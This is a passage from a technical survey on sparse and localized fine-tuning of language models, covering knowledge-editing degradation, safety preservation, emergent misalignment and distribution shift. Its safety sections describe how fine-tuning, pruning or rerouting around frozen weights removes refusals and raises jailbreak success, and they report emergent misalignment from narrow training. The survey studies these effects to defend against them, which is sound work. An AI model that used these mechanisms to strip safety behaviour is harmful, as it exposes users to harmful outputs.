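One proposed cause of the gradual damage is that the norm of the edited matrices (the overall size of their entries) keeps growing. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that this norm always rises with the number of updates, whether they come from an editing method or from fine-tuning the same part of the model.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, explain why growth in the norms of edited matrices would do harm. A matrix with a larger norm adds larger vectors to the residual stream, and these outweigh the vectors from other layers. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the norms of the edited matrices had grown more than tenfold. The five edited layers then produced about 85% of the total length of all the vectors added to the stream.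 Layer 8's share alone had risen from 1% to almost 40%.

Their method, ENCORE, adds a penalty for distance from the original weights to MEMIT's objective:

$$\lambda_p\lVert \hat W K_0 - W_0K_0\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat W K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lambda_n\lVert \hat W - W_0\rVert^2$$

The term with $K_0$ keeps the outputs for old keys the same, the term with $K_1$ writes the new facts, and the last term keeps the matrix near its starting point $W_0$. ENCORE also stops optimizing each fact once it becomes the model's most likely answer. Without this early stopping, edited facts had probabilities of 75–99% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 49% for facts the model had learned in pretraining.

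With ENCORE, Llama 3 8B received 10,000 edits, in batches of 100, with no noticeable loss on six general tasks. This doesn't prove that norm growth causes the breakdown, because ENCORE's penalty limits every kind of change to the weights. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tests this more specifically by rescaling each new value vector to a length typical of the original model, without changing its direction. This delayed the breakdown more than fourfold on average, even when edits were made one at a time.

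### AlphaEdit

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) restrict the direction of each edit instead of its size. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component, which are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues below 0.01. They then multiply the edit $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of the edit in these directions. If these small eigenvalues were exactly zero, $\Delta P K_0$ would be zero, and every old key would produce the same value as before.

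In the toy example, suppose the key to protect is $(1, 0)$. The projection then allows changes only in the second column, and the edit becomes

$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1, 1)$ still produces $(3, 0)$, and $(1, 0)$ keeps its old value. Here the projection freezes one column, much as Source-Shielded Updates does, but in a real model the protected directions mix many columns. Like a mask, the projection leaves fewer directions available, so the edit has to be 41% longer.

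These are results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits, again in batches:

| Method | Edits that worked | Related facts still intact | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 89.5% | 635 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 46.6% | 234 |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% | 449 |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% | 437 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% | 622 |

An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. AlphaEdit did best on all three measures, but the model still lost more than 20 points on related facts. The projection protects only the directions found in the Wikipedia sample, and the new fact may share other directions with related facts.

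AlphaEdit also deteriorates after enough edits. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues ran it for 10,000 edits on the same model, and the norm of the edited matrices doubled. Only 72.7% of the edits still worked and 52.9% of related facts were intact, compared with 88.8% and 60.1% for ENCORE. Even ENCORE's figure for related facts is far below the 89.5% that Fang and colleagues measured before editing, so a model can keep steady scores on general tasks despite a lot of local damage.

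### Warning signs

The general check that takes the least computation is measuring perplexity on a fixed set of ordinary sentences. Yang, Sun and colleagues used as few as 50 sentences and found that as perplexity rose, scores on other tasks fell. A rise relative to the original model is a better warning sign than any fixed threshold. Their threshold of 1,000 catches only outright collapse. After the 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 99.8, but its score on factual questions had dropped from 18.6% to 1.2%.

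Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage because the model only has to rank a few given answers. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, yet the model still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, down from 73.3%. The usual editing test, which checks whether answers to a sample of unrelated questions have changed, can also miss it. One edit to GPT-2 XL got a perfect score on this test but raised the model's perplexity to 6,275.

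Some signs of damage are visible in the weights before running a benchmark. With ROME, a denominator far below its usual value indicates a dangerous edit before it is applied. For other methods, a sudden jump in the distance between old and new weights can also indicate a dangerous edit, and a steadily growing matrix norm indicates gradual damage. Low perplexity can also mean that the edits failed. MEMIT kept GPT-2 XL stable through 107 difficult edits, but only 23 of them worked, so practitioners also need to keep testing whether the model has learned the intended facts.

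## Whether sparse updates preserve safety behavior

A model can lose the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests even while its perplexity and general benchmark scores stay steady. Sparsity alone does not prevent this. In one recent comparison, a model kept nearly all of its refusals when training updated only 10% of the weights and avoided the safety-related ones, but lost many when the same share of weights was chosen at random.

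Most studies measure the damage to safety behavior by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The test requests include both plain requests and jailbreaks, which disguise the request or add text designed to get around a refusal.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for one pass through the Alpaca instruction data, then gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the responses. The share of responses rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on deliberately harmful examples weakened safety much more, even with far less data. The fine-tuned models still did well on ordinary tasks.

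Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens safety because the model forgets its safety training, or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Both explanations are plausible. Almost every request in ordinary instruction data gets an answer, so training on it makes answering more probable, and the loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but using 1,000 gave no further improvement.

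Newer results are less uniform. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four small Llama and Qwen chat models on tasks with checkable answers. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. After five passes, only the 1-billion-weight Llama was more harmful on average than before training. The two 8-billion-weight models were about as harmful as before, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer.

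Some of those safety scores were misleading. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word often answered harmful requests the same way, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by performance on the new task and only then compare safety.

### Why freezing the safety weights can fail

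In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that the chat versions of Llama 2 need for refusals but not for other tasks. Removing such weights, less than 3% of the total, raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. By contrast, removing a single critical weight can ruin everything a model does. But many weights serve both safety and general tasks. When they removed the weights that scored highest for safety without sparing those that general tasks need, accuracy fell to about 35%.

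If refusals depend on so few weights, freezing them looks like an easy fix. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning the 7B model on small numbers of ordinary Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success afterwards:

| Share of weights frozen, highest safety scores first | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
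| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when there was very little training. With 100 examples, freezing almost half of them made no difference. The improvement at ten examples could come partly from the model learning less of the new task, since there is no new-task score to rule this out. The attack success rates are much higher than those Qi, Zeng and colleagues found with Alpaca, probably in part because Wei and colleagues count any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless.

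They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. As a toy example of how this could happen, suppose a model refuses whenever $3x_1 + wx_2$ is above 2, where $x_1$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for others, $x_2$ is 1 for every request, and $w$ starts at zero. A harmful request gives 3, so the model refuses.

Now suppose we freeze the weight of 3 and train the model on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Training lowers $w$, because a lower $w$ makes refusals even less likely on the training data. Once $w$ reaches −1.5, a harmful request gives only 1.5 and the model answers it, although the frozen weight hasn't changed. Changes in earlier layers could have the same effect by shrinking $x_1$.

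A safety score can miss $w$. Wei and colleagues score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates the effect of deleting it. Because $w$ is already zero, deleting it changes nothing and its score is zero, even though changing its value can switch off the refusal. A mask chosen before training also can't account for pathways that form later. *ASCENT* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind fix the protected directions in advance, and proposes recalculating them periodically during fine-tuning.

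Attempts to remove harmful behavior from the weights are similarly fragile. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights to zero, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks that prevented them from refusing. They mostly kept their general abilities but refused harmless questions about finance more often. Training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful behavior.

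### Freezing safety weights at equal task performance

Later work has had more success with a different score and a much sparser mask. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score each weight by how much moving it would affect safety:

$$\text{score}_i = \sigma_i \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

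$S$ is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the model's response to a harmful request is safe. The standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is a proxy for how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weight. Under this rule, $w$ in the toy example would get a positive score. High scores also correspond to sensitive weights in practice. In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, adding noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights raised attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.3% to 59.1%. Adding noise to a random 1% raised it to only 15.6%.

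Their method for preserving safety, SPA, trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. They compared it with a random 10% mask and with RSN-Tune, an earlier method based on safety neurons, at the same density. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after training on school mathematics:

| Weights trained | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
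| None | 71.1% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| Random 10% | 77.8% | 26.1% | 47.1% |
| RSN-Tune, 10% | 77.5% | 24.6% | 45.3% |
| SPA, 10% | 78.0% | 15.6% | 32.3% |

All three masks had the same density and produced almost the same mathematics score, so neither sparsity nor learning less of the task explains SPA's advantage. The pattern held for three models and three tasks. Attack success on HarmBench rose by at most 1.1 points with SPA and by 8.8 to 11.4 points with random masks. The experiment didn't include full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether a random mask protects safety at all.

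Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, did compare a mask with full fine-tuning. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on school mathematics and averaged attack success over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Freezing weights important for safety | 40.4% | 9.2% |
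| WSR-Tune | 39.0% | 6.9% |

Freezing safety-related weights more than halved attack success and reduced accuracy by less than one point. The loss was small here, although *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) argues that freezing such weights inherently limits adaptability.

Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, freezes combinations of weights instead of individual weights. Suppose harmful requests usually activate two input features together, in the pattern (1, 1). If only one of the two weights is frozen, training can still change the output for this pattern by changing the other. WSR-Tune would freeze the sum of the two weights. Training could then raise one weight by 0.3 and lower the other by 0.3, which changes the output for (1, −1) but not for (1, 1).

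To find such patterns, the method runs harmful requests and their refusals through the model and computes the main directions $U$ of each layer's inputs. It rewrites the weight matrix as $\tilde W = WU$ and freezes the 10% of entries in $\tilde W$ with the largest gradients on the safety data. This resembles AlphaEdit's projection, except that each output can protect different directions. At least 98% of the original weights can still change, so protecting safety doesn't require a sparse update.

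On the five other models tested, WSR-Tune was both safer and more accurate than full fine-tuning, but the full fine-tuning baseline looks weak in at least one case. On Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning scored 12.1% on a set of harder mathematics problems, with attack success of 9.3%. WSR-Tune scored 13.7% with attack success of 5.6%, and ordinary LoRA scored 25.3% with 5.8%. Better settings for full fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap with WSR-Tune.

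Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, which protects safety neurons making up at most 1% of the model. It left all six models less safe than full fine-tuning did, and attack success on Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.4%. Protecting so few weights can hardly cause that much harm by itself, so something else in the training setup probably contributed. RSN-Tune did similarly badly in their tests, but Qi, Wu and colleagues found it slightly safer than a random mask, so results for the same method can depend a lot on who runs it and how.

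Earlier experiments with half fine-tuning suggested that mixing old data into the training data helps more than freezing weights. However, adding safety examples equal to 10% of the task data lowered attack success on all four Llama models but raised it on Qwen and Gemma. WSR-Tune was safer than mixing on all six models. Source-Shielded Updates also kept safety scores nearly unchanged at 7 billion weights, although Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't design its mask specifically for safety. Protecting heavily used input features in general may therefore be enough to preserve safety when the new data is harmless.

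### Training only the safety weights

The same scores can guide training that adds safety to a model. Qi, Wu and colleagues took models with no explicit safety training and trained the top-scoring 1% of their weights on safe responses for 100 steps. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 7.4%. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 34.8%, and LoRA lowered it to 26.9%. A sparse update can evidently strengthen or weaken safety behavior a great deal if it changes the right weights.

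Training on refusals alone could make a model refuse everything. *NeST* (2026), which also freezes everything except selected safety neurons, trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless ones paired with helpful answers. It groups the selected neurons into clusters that share an update. After training, developers can add the learned changes to the original weights, so the model runs no slower.

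### LoRI and training safety first

Instead of protecting existing safety weights, a developer can train safety into an adapter and then try to keep it there while teaching the adapter something else. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, do this with a modified form of LoRA. For each task $t$, they freeze one of the two thin matrices at random values and train a masked part of the other:

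$$\Delta_t = A_t(B_t \odot M_t)$$

They write the two matrices in the opposite order from the earlier LoRA formula. To choose the mask $M_t$, they first train all of $B_t$ and keep the positions of the largest 10% of entries across the whole model. They then reset $B_t$ to zero and train only the entries at those positions. At rank 32, this trains 4.4 million parameters in Llama 3 8B, compared with 84 million for LoRA.

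The 90% sparsity applies to $B_t$, not to the model's weights. A column of the weight matrix stays unchanged only if the mask blocks all 32 entries in the corresponding column of $B_t$. A random mask would do this for about 3% of columns ($0.9^{32}$), so training would still change about 97% of the weights.

Zhang, You and colleagues first trained models on instructions that included 2,000 safety examples and measured how often they refused harmful requests:

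| Method | Refusals, Llama 3 8B | Refusals, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| LoRA | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| LoRI with all of $B_t$ trained | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| LoRI with 90% sparsity in $B_t$ | 93.8% | 95.9% |

These scores measure how well each method learns safety behavior. To test whether that behavior lasts, they took Llama 3 adapters trained on safety and trained them further on language understanding, mathematics or code, in separate runs. LoRA lost much of its safety training, most severely after language understanding, which had about 170,000 examples. Sparse LoRI kept the most, and its refusal rate after the further training was higher than the unmasked version's had been right after safety training.

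This is probably partly because sparse LoRI generally learned the new tasks less well than the version without a mask. The comparison with LoRA is less clear. When trained on one task alone, sparse LoRI solved slightly fewer mathematics problems than LoRA (62.7% against 64.4%) but did much better on code. LoRA also used the same settings as LoRI without a mask, which may not have suited LoRA.

The masks for safety and later tasks can overlap. Zhang, You and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would require recalculating the masks and might hurt new learning. They report an average overlap of about 1%. If that is a share of all the entries in $B_t$, it equals the overlap expected by chance between two unrelated 10% masks, and later training could overwrite about a tenth of the entries that safety training used. Even without overlap, the new entries could change the same columns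 of the weight matrix and allow the kind of rerouting in the toy example.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to its training data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes this result, reproduces it, and finds more misalignment after training on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance.

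Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses this setup with a single adapter on a 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model. On a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains only 8,192 numbers, so training few parameters doesn't necessarily keep a change in behavior narrow. But LoRA updates are low-rank and dense, so this result isn't evidence about sparse updates.

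Orgad and colleagues identified a sparse set of weights that contributes to emergent misalignment and set them to zero before fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, but showed less misalignment in other areas. Removing weights identified with one kind of bad advice often also helped when the models were trained on another kind, while removing random weights didn't help. This suggests that freezing the right weights might limit the spread of misalignment, although the experiments removed weights rather than freezing them.

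It is unclear how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect is concentrated in models with more than 200 billion weights. This fits poorly with the results from small adapters on a much smaller model, though differences in training data or in how consistency was defined may explain the mismatch. Stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the new-task performance.

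Early stopping may work partly because the model learns less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no convincing example of a run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

Targeted protection can also fail when training runs longer. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behavior and adds a training penalty for strengthening them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the new task, but the misalignment returned when training continued for long enough. The paper presents evidence that other features or layers were then producing it, much as Wei and colleagues suspected for frozen safety weights.

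## Generalization from small datasets and performance under distribution shift

Freezing most of a model's weights might also help with the new task itself by reducing overfitting, in which a model trained on few examples learns their accidental features and does worse on new ones. But sparsity alone is a weak regularizer (a limit on training that reduces overfitting), and the choice of which weights to train matters more. Distribution shift, where the test data differ from the fine-tuning data, is a separate problem. The best weights to train depend on the kind of shift, and in one comparison across ten shifts, the best method trained every weight.

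### A stability bound for sparse training

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, make a theoretical case that sparsity limits overfitting. They write masked training as

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert (I-M)(\theta-\theta^0)\rVert^2 = 0$$

where $M$ is a matrix with the mask along its diagonal, so the constraint holds the frozen weights at their pretrained values. They then turn the constraint into a penalty and average it over random masks of density $p$, which gives

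$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + (1-p)\lVert\theta-\theta^0\rVert^2$$

A lower density now means a stronger pull towards the pretrained weights. Suppose training finds the minimum of this loss. Removing one of the $n$ training examples then changes the loss on that example, on average, by at most

$$\frac{2\rho^2}{(\Lambda_{\min} + 2(1-p))\,n}$$

Here $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, and $\Lambda_{\min}$ is the lowest curvature of the new-task loss in any direction. If the loss on an example barely depends on whether the model trained on that example, the model hasn't memorized it, so this stability also limits the gap between training and test error. The proof assumes that the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction at the solution, and that removing one example moves the solution only slightly.

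Density has a fairly small effect on this bound once the mask is at all sparse. Large models have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so we can take $\Lambda_{\min} = 0$. Cutting the density from 50% to 0.5% then lowers the bound from $2\rho^2/n$ to about $\rho^2/n$, the same improvement as doubling the number of training examples. Training error can rise when few weights are trainable, which may cancel the benefit of the tighter bound.

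A more serious problem is that the bound applies to the penalty, not the mask. The penalty pulls on every weight, while a mask leaves some weights unconstrained. The penalty's strength is also arbitrary, because the derivation works with any positive multiplier and each one gives a different bound.

Even if the bound did apply to masks, it would cover only unseen examples of the new task. Both $\rho$ and $\Lambda_{\min}$ describe the new-task loss, and no term depends on the old tasks. Two masks of equal density would have the same bound, yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found very different amounts of forgetting at equal density. The bound doesn't cover distribution shift either, since it assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

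Fu and colleagues also tested sparse training on RoBERTa with seven language tasks, running each method ten times. The sparse methods here trained 0.5% of the weights:

| Weights trained | Average score | Average standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.78 | 2.60 |
| Random | 74.55 | 2.46 |
| Largest pretrained values | 73.85 | 1.99 |
| Largest new-task gradients | 77.12 | 1.51 |

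Random selection of weights scored slightly below full fine-tuning in Fu and colleagues' averages, although they state that even random selection does better. When they left out a different 10% of the training examples in each run, the two methods were nearly equal, at 74.83 and 74.81. Choosing weights by their gradients gave a clear gain, so which weights were tuned mattered much more than how many. At very low densities, scores became unstable and then fell sharply, because the model could no longer fit the training data.

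### Child-Tuning on small datasets

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested two versions of Child-Tuning in *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*. One draws a new random mask at every step, so nearly every weight changes over a run and the final update isn't sparse. The other trains only a fixed set of weights, the 10–30% with the highest Fisher information on the new task.

With 1,000 training examples for each of eight tasks, BERT averaged 72.29 after full fine-tuning, 73.71 with changing masks and 74.53 with the fixed mask. About two fifths of the fixed mask's gain came from one task, MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

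A comparison on four tasks with their full training sets helps separate sparsity from other kinds of regularization. Full fine-tuning averaged 78.42, and the other methods changed that score as follows:

| Method | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | +0.18 |
| Penalty for distance from the pretrained weights | +0.67 |
| Randomly resetting weights to pretrained values during training | +0.84 |
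| New random mask at every step | +0.87 |
| Fixed mask, highest Fisher information | +1.50 |

The fixed random mask, the best test of sparsity by itself, barely helped. The distance penalty, which is close to what Fu and colleagues' bound describes, updates all the weights and improved results more than the random mask did. Fine-tuning only the weights with the lowest Fisher information scored about 5 points below full fine-tuning.

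The largest gain Xu and colleagues report, 8.6 points on the ELECTRA model, probably has little to do with overfitting. Nearly all of it came from two tasks. On one of them, full fine-tuning averaged 47.4 and the fixed mask averaged 70.6. A gap that large suggests some of the full fine-tuning runs failed to train properly. On RoBERTa, the gain was 0.5 points.

More training data can remove the advantage of a sparse mask, as it did in Xu and Zhang's reading comprehension experiment.

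Sparse updates don't clearly outperform low-rank ones on very small datasets. *Sparsity Outperforms Low-Rank Projections in Few-Shot Adaptation* (2025) tests image classifiers with four training examples per class. On handwritten characters, the sparse method scored 34.2% at its 1% setting and a rank-16 method scored 32.8%, with error margins of 1.8 and 1.5 points. On six other datasets, the differences between these two settings were mostly within the error margins.

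Child-Tuning also improved results on data from sources not used in training, by about as much as on data from the training source. After training on 5,000 MNLI examples, BERT with the fixed mask beat full fine-tuning by 1.3 points on MNLI and by an average of 1.5 points on related datasets from other sources. With SNLI as the training set, the gain was 0.8 points both on SNLI and on the related datasets. The mask seems to have made the model slightly better overall without making it especially robust to distribution shift.

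A different test gives stronger evidence that the mask preserved general features. Xu and colleagues trained BERT to recognize paraphrases, froze it, and trained a new output layer for each of four other tasks. The average score on those four tasks was 58.95 when BERT had been fully fine-tuned on paraphrases and 66.01 when it had been trained with a fixed mask.

### How a random output layer distorts features

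A typical classifier has a pretrained network that turns each input into a list of features and a new output layer that turns those features into an answer. The output layer usually starts with random weights. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that this random start can make full fine-tuning do worse on unfamiliar data than training the output layer alone.

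In a toy version, the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained network computes the single feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The output layer multiplies the feature by $v$, which starts at zero and should be 1. $x_2$ is zero in every training example.

If only $v$ can change, it rises to 1 and the model is right on all inputs. Full fine-tuning raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1, which with small steps happens at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. But $b_2$ stays at 1, because $x_2$ is zero in all the training inputs. The model then computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which is perfect on the training data and wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that it happens in two-layer linear networks when the pretrained features are good and the test inputs vary in directions that the training data don't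 cover.

The proposed remedy is to train the output layer first and then the whole model. In the toy version, $v$ is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error and the parameters don't change.

They tested all three approaches on image classifiers, using six training datasets and ten shifted test sets. For instance, one classifier was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

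| Training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the output layer is the extreme case of freezing, since it leaves every pretrained weight unchanged. It did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, though three of those accounted for most of the average gain. It did worse on the other two, where the test sets closely imitated the training data. The best method on both measures was a dense update from a better starting point, so robustness here didn't require sparsity.

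Full fine-tuning with early stopping was less accurate on the shifted data than training the output layer alone (61.3% compared with 67.1%). This was true even though Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best accuracy on that data, which a developer normally couldn't do.

Measurements on one dataset support the explanation, though the effect is weaker than in the toy version. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones. Training the output layer first reduced both movements by a factor of roughly 20.

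This mechanism matters most for classifiers. A language model that answers in text normally keeps its pretrained output layer, so fine-tuning doesn't have to compensate for a randomly initialized one.

### The best layers depend on the shift

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took models that had learned a task from a large dataset and fine-tuned them on a small labeled sample of the shifted data, training one block of layers at a time and freezing the rest. The experiments therefore measure how well a model adapts to a known shift, which is easier than coping with an unseen one.

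For corrupted images, training only the first block worked best, beating full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on average. When the categories stayed the same but contained new varieties, such as different vegetables, training a middle block worked best. When the relation between the features and the labels changed, training the last layer worked best. Intuitively, each kind of shift affects one stage of the computation. If someone renumbers the labels, for example, the old features are still useful and only the output layer has to change.

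Two natural shifts had opposite solutions. One involved medical images from a new hospital, and the other satellite images from different places and times:

| Layers trained | Medical images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer (the first) | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Output layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

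Training only the embedding layer worked best on the medical images and barely helped on the satellite images, while training only the last three layers did the reverse. So no fixed choice of layers can be robust to all shifts. Choosing layers automatically from their gradients beat full fine-tuning but not the best manual choice. The advantage of training one block shrank with more training data and was smaller with the AdamW optimizer.

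Lee and colleagues also had models adapt to corrupted, unlabeled test images. When the model returned to its original weights after each image, training all the weights worked best, reaching 71.7% accuracy compared with 69.0% for training only the first layer. When the changes accumulated across images, training only the first layer reached 75.4% and training all the weights reached 69.7%. On a harder dataset, again with accumulating changes, training only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while training all the weights reduced it to 1.8%. In this setting, freezing most layers seems to help mainly by stopping small errors from building up.

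### GaLLoP: large gradients and small weights

Choudhary, Sulaiman and colleagues (2025), in *GaLLoP*, tested sparse training under distribution shift on larger language models. Their method scores each weight by

$$s_i = \frac{|g_i|}{|\theta^0_i| + \epsilon}$$

where $g_i$ is the new-task gradient, $\theta^0_i$ is the pretrained weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.002 scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.004 scores only 0.08. GaLLoP trains the highest-scoring weights through a fixed mask.

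The reasoning is that weights with large gradients help most with the new task and that small weights matter least to the old tasks. The second claim is doubtful, because a model can be just as sensitive to changes in small weights as in large ones. *GEM*, another 2025 method, ranks weights by a similar ratio for nearly the opposite reason. The rationale is that a change alters the model's behavior more when it is large relative to the weight's size.

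Choudhary and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B on one of eight commonsense question sets at a time, then tested them on that set and the other seven. They trained between 0.24% and 2.86% of the weights. On Llama, GaLLoP had the best average on both familiar and unfamiliar sets at every fraction of weights tested. It was about 10 points ahead of SAFT, which selects weights by gradient alone, and its average on the unfamiliar sets never fell below the original model's. Ansell and colleagues' method, which changes its mask during training, learned the familiar set well but scored at least 30 points lower on the others.

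Much of the failure on unfamiliar sets came from answering in the wrong format. Some sets expect replies such as "answer2", while others expect "option1", "solution1" or "true". A Gemma model trained with LoRA on one set replied "option1" to a science question whose choices were "answer1" to "answer4", though it may still have been able to answer correctly in the right format. Format also explains why the original Gemma scored only 3–4%. That score could hardly fall further, so only the Llama results are informative about forgetting.

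Full fine-tuning, the dense baseline, roughly matched GaLLoP with Gemma but failed with Llama, even on the dataset it had trained on. Choudhary and colleagues blame Llama's longer pretraining, which they think makes a model more sensitive to changes. But Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same size of Llama 3 on mathematics without this failure, so the settings may be the cause. The GaLLoP experiments also used each dataset's test questions to decide when to stop training, which somewhat inflates every method's scores on familiar data.

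Averaging the original and fully fine-tuned weights helped little, but the test was weak. Choudhary and colleagues tried only an equal mixture, and on Llama, full fine-tuning had already broken one of the two models they averaged.

In an experiment on Gemma, training only the smallest weights gave accuracies of about 50–70% on the familiar set and 30–40% on the others, while training only the largest left the model no better than before. This seems to support training small weights, but it may only show which weights a low learning rate can train. The main GaLLoP runs used a learning rate of 0.00002 and the BF16 number format. If the program kept no more precise copy of the weights, rounding would erase a step of that size for any weight above about 0.008, and the largest weights would never have changed. Even with a precise copy, the rate was well below those that worked best for Xu and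 Zhang's random masks at similar densities.

Overfitting to small datasets doesn't explain GaLLoP's advantage. On Gemma, DoRA, a variant of LoRA, beat GaLLoP on both familiar and unfamiliar questions only after training on the two smallest datasets, which have about 1,100 and 2,300 examples. LoRA and DoRA broke down on the larger datasets, most completely on the largest, which has about 63,000 examples, whereas overfitting usually gets less severe with more data. Every run could make up to three passes through its data, so larger datasets also meant more training steps, and the damage probably came from the weights changing more.

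Training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* cites a finding by Shuttleworth and colleagues that LoRA is less robust to distribution shift when its rank is low. But in the GaLLoP experiments, LoRA on Gemma often did worse on unfamiliar questions as its rank rose.

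## Separate masks for tasks learned in sequence

When a model learns several tasks in sequence, parameter isolation gives each task its own weights and freezes them before training on the next task begins. This can prevent forgetting completely, but only if the network switches off later tasks' weights whenever it runs an earlier task, which a language model that handles mixed requests usually can't do. In experiments with language models, separate masks have reduced forgetting without eliminating it.

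### How PackNet divides up a network

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, applied parameter isolation to image classifiers. They started with VGG-16, a network with about 134 million weights below its output layer. It had already learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. They then added new tasks in these steps:

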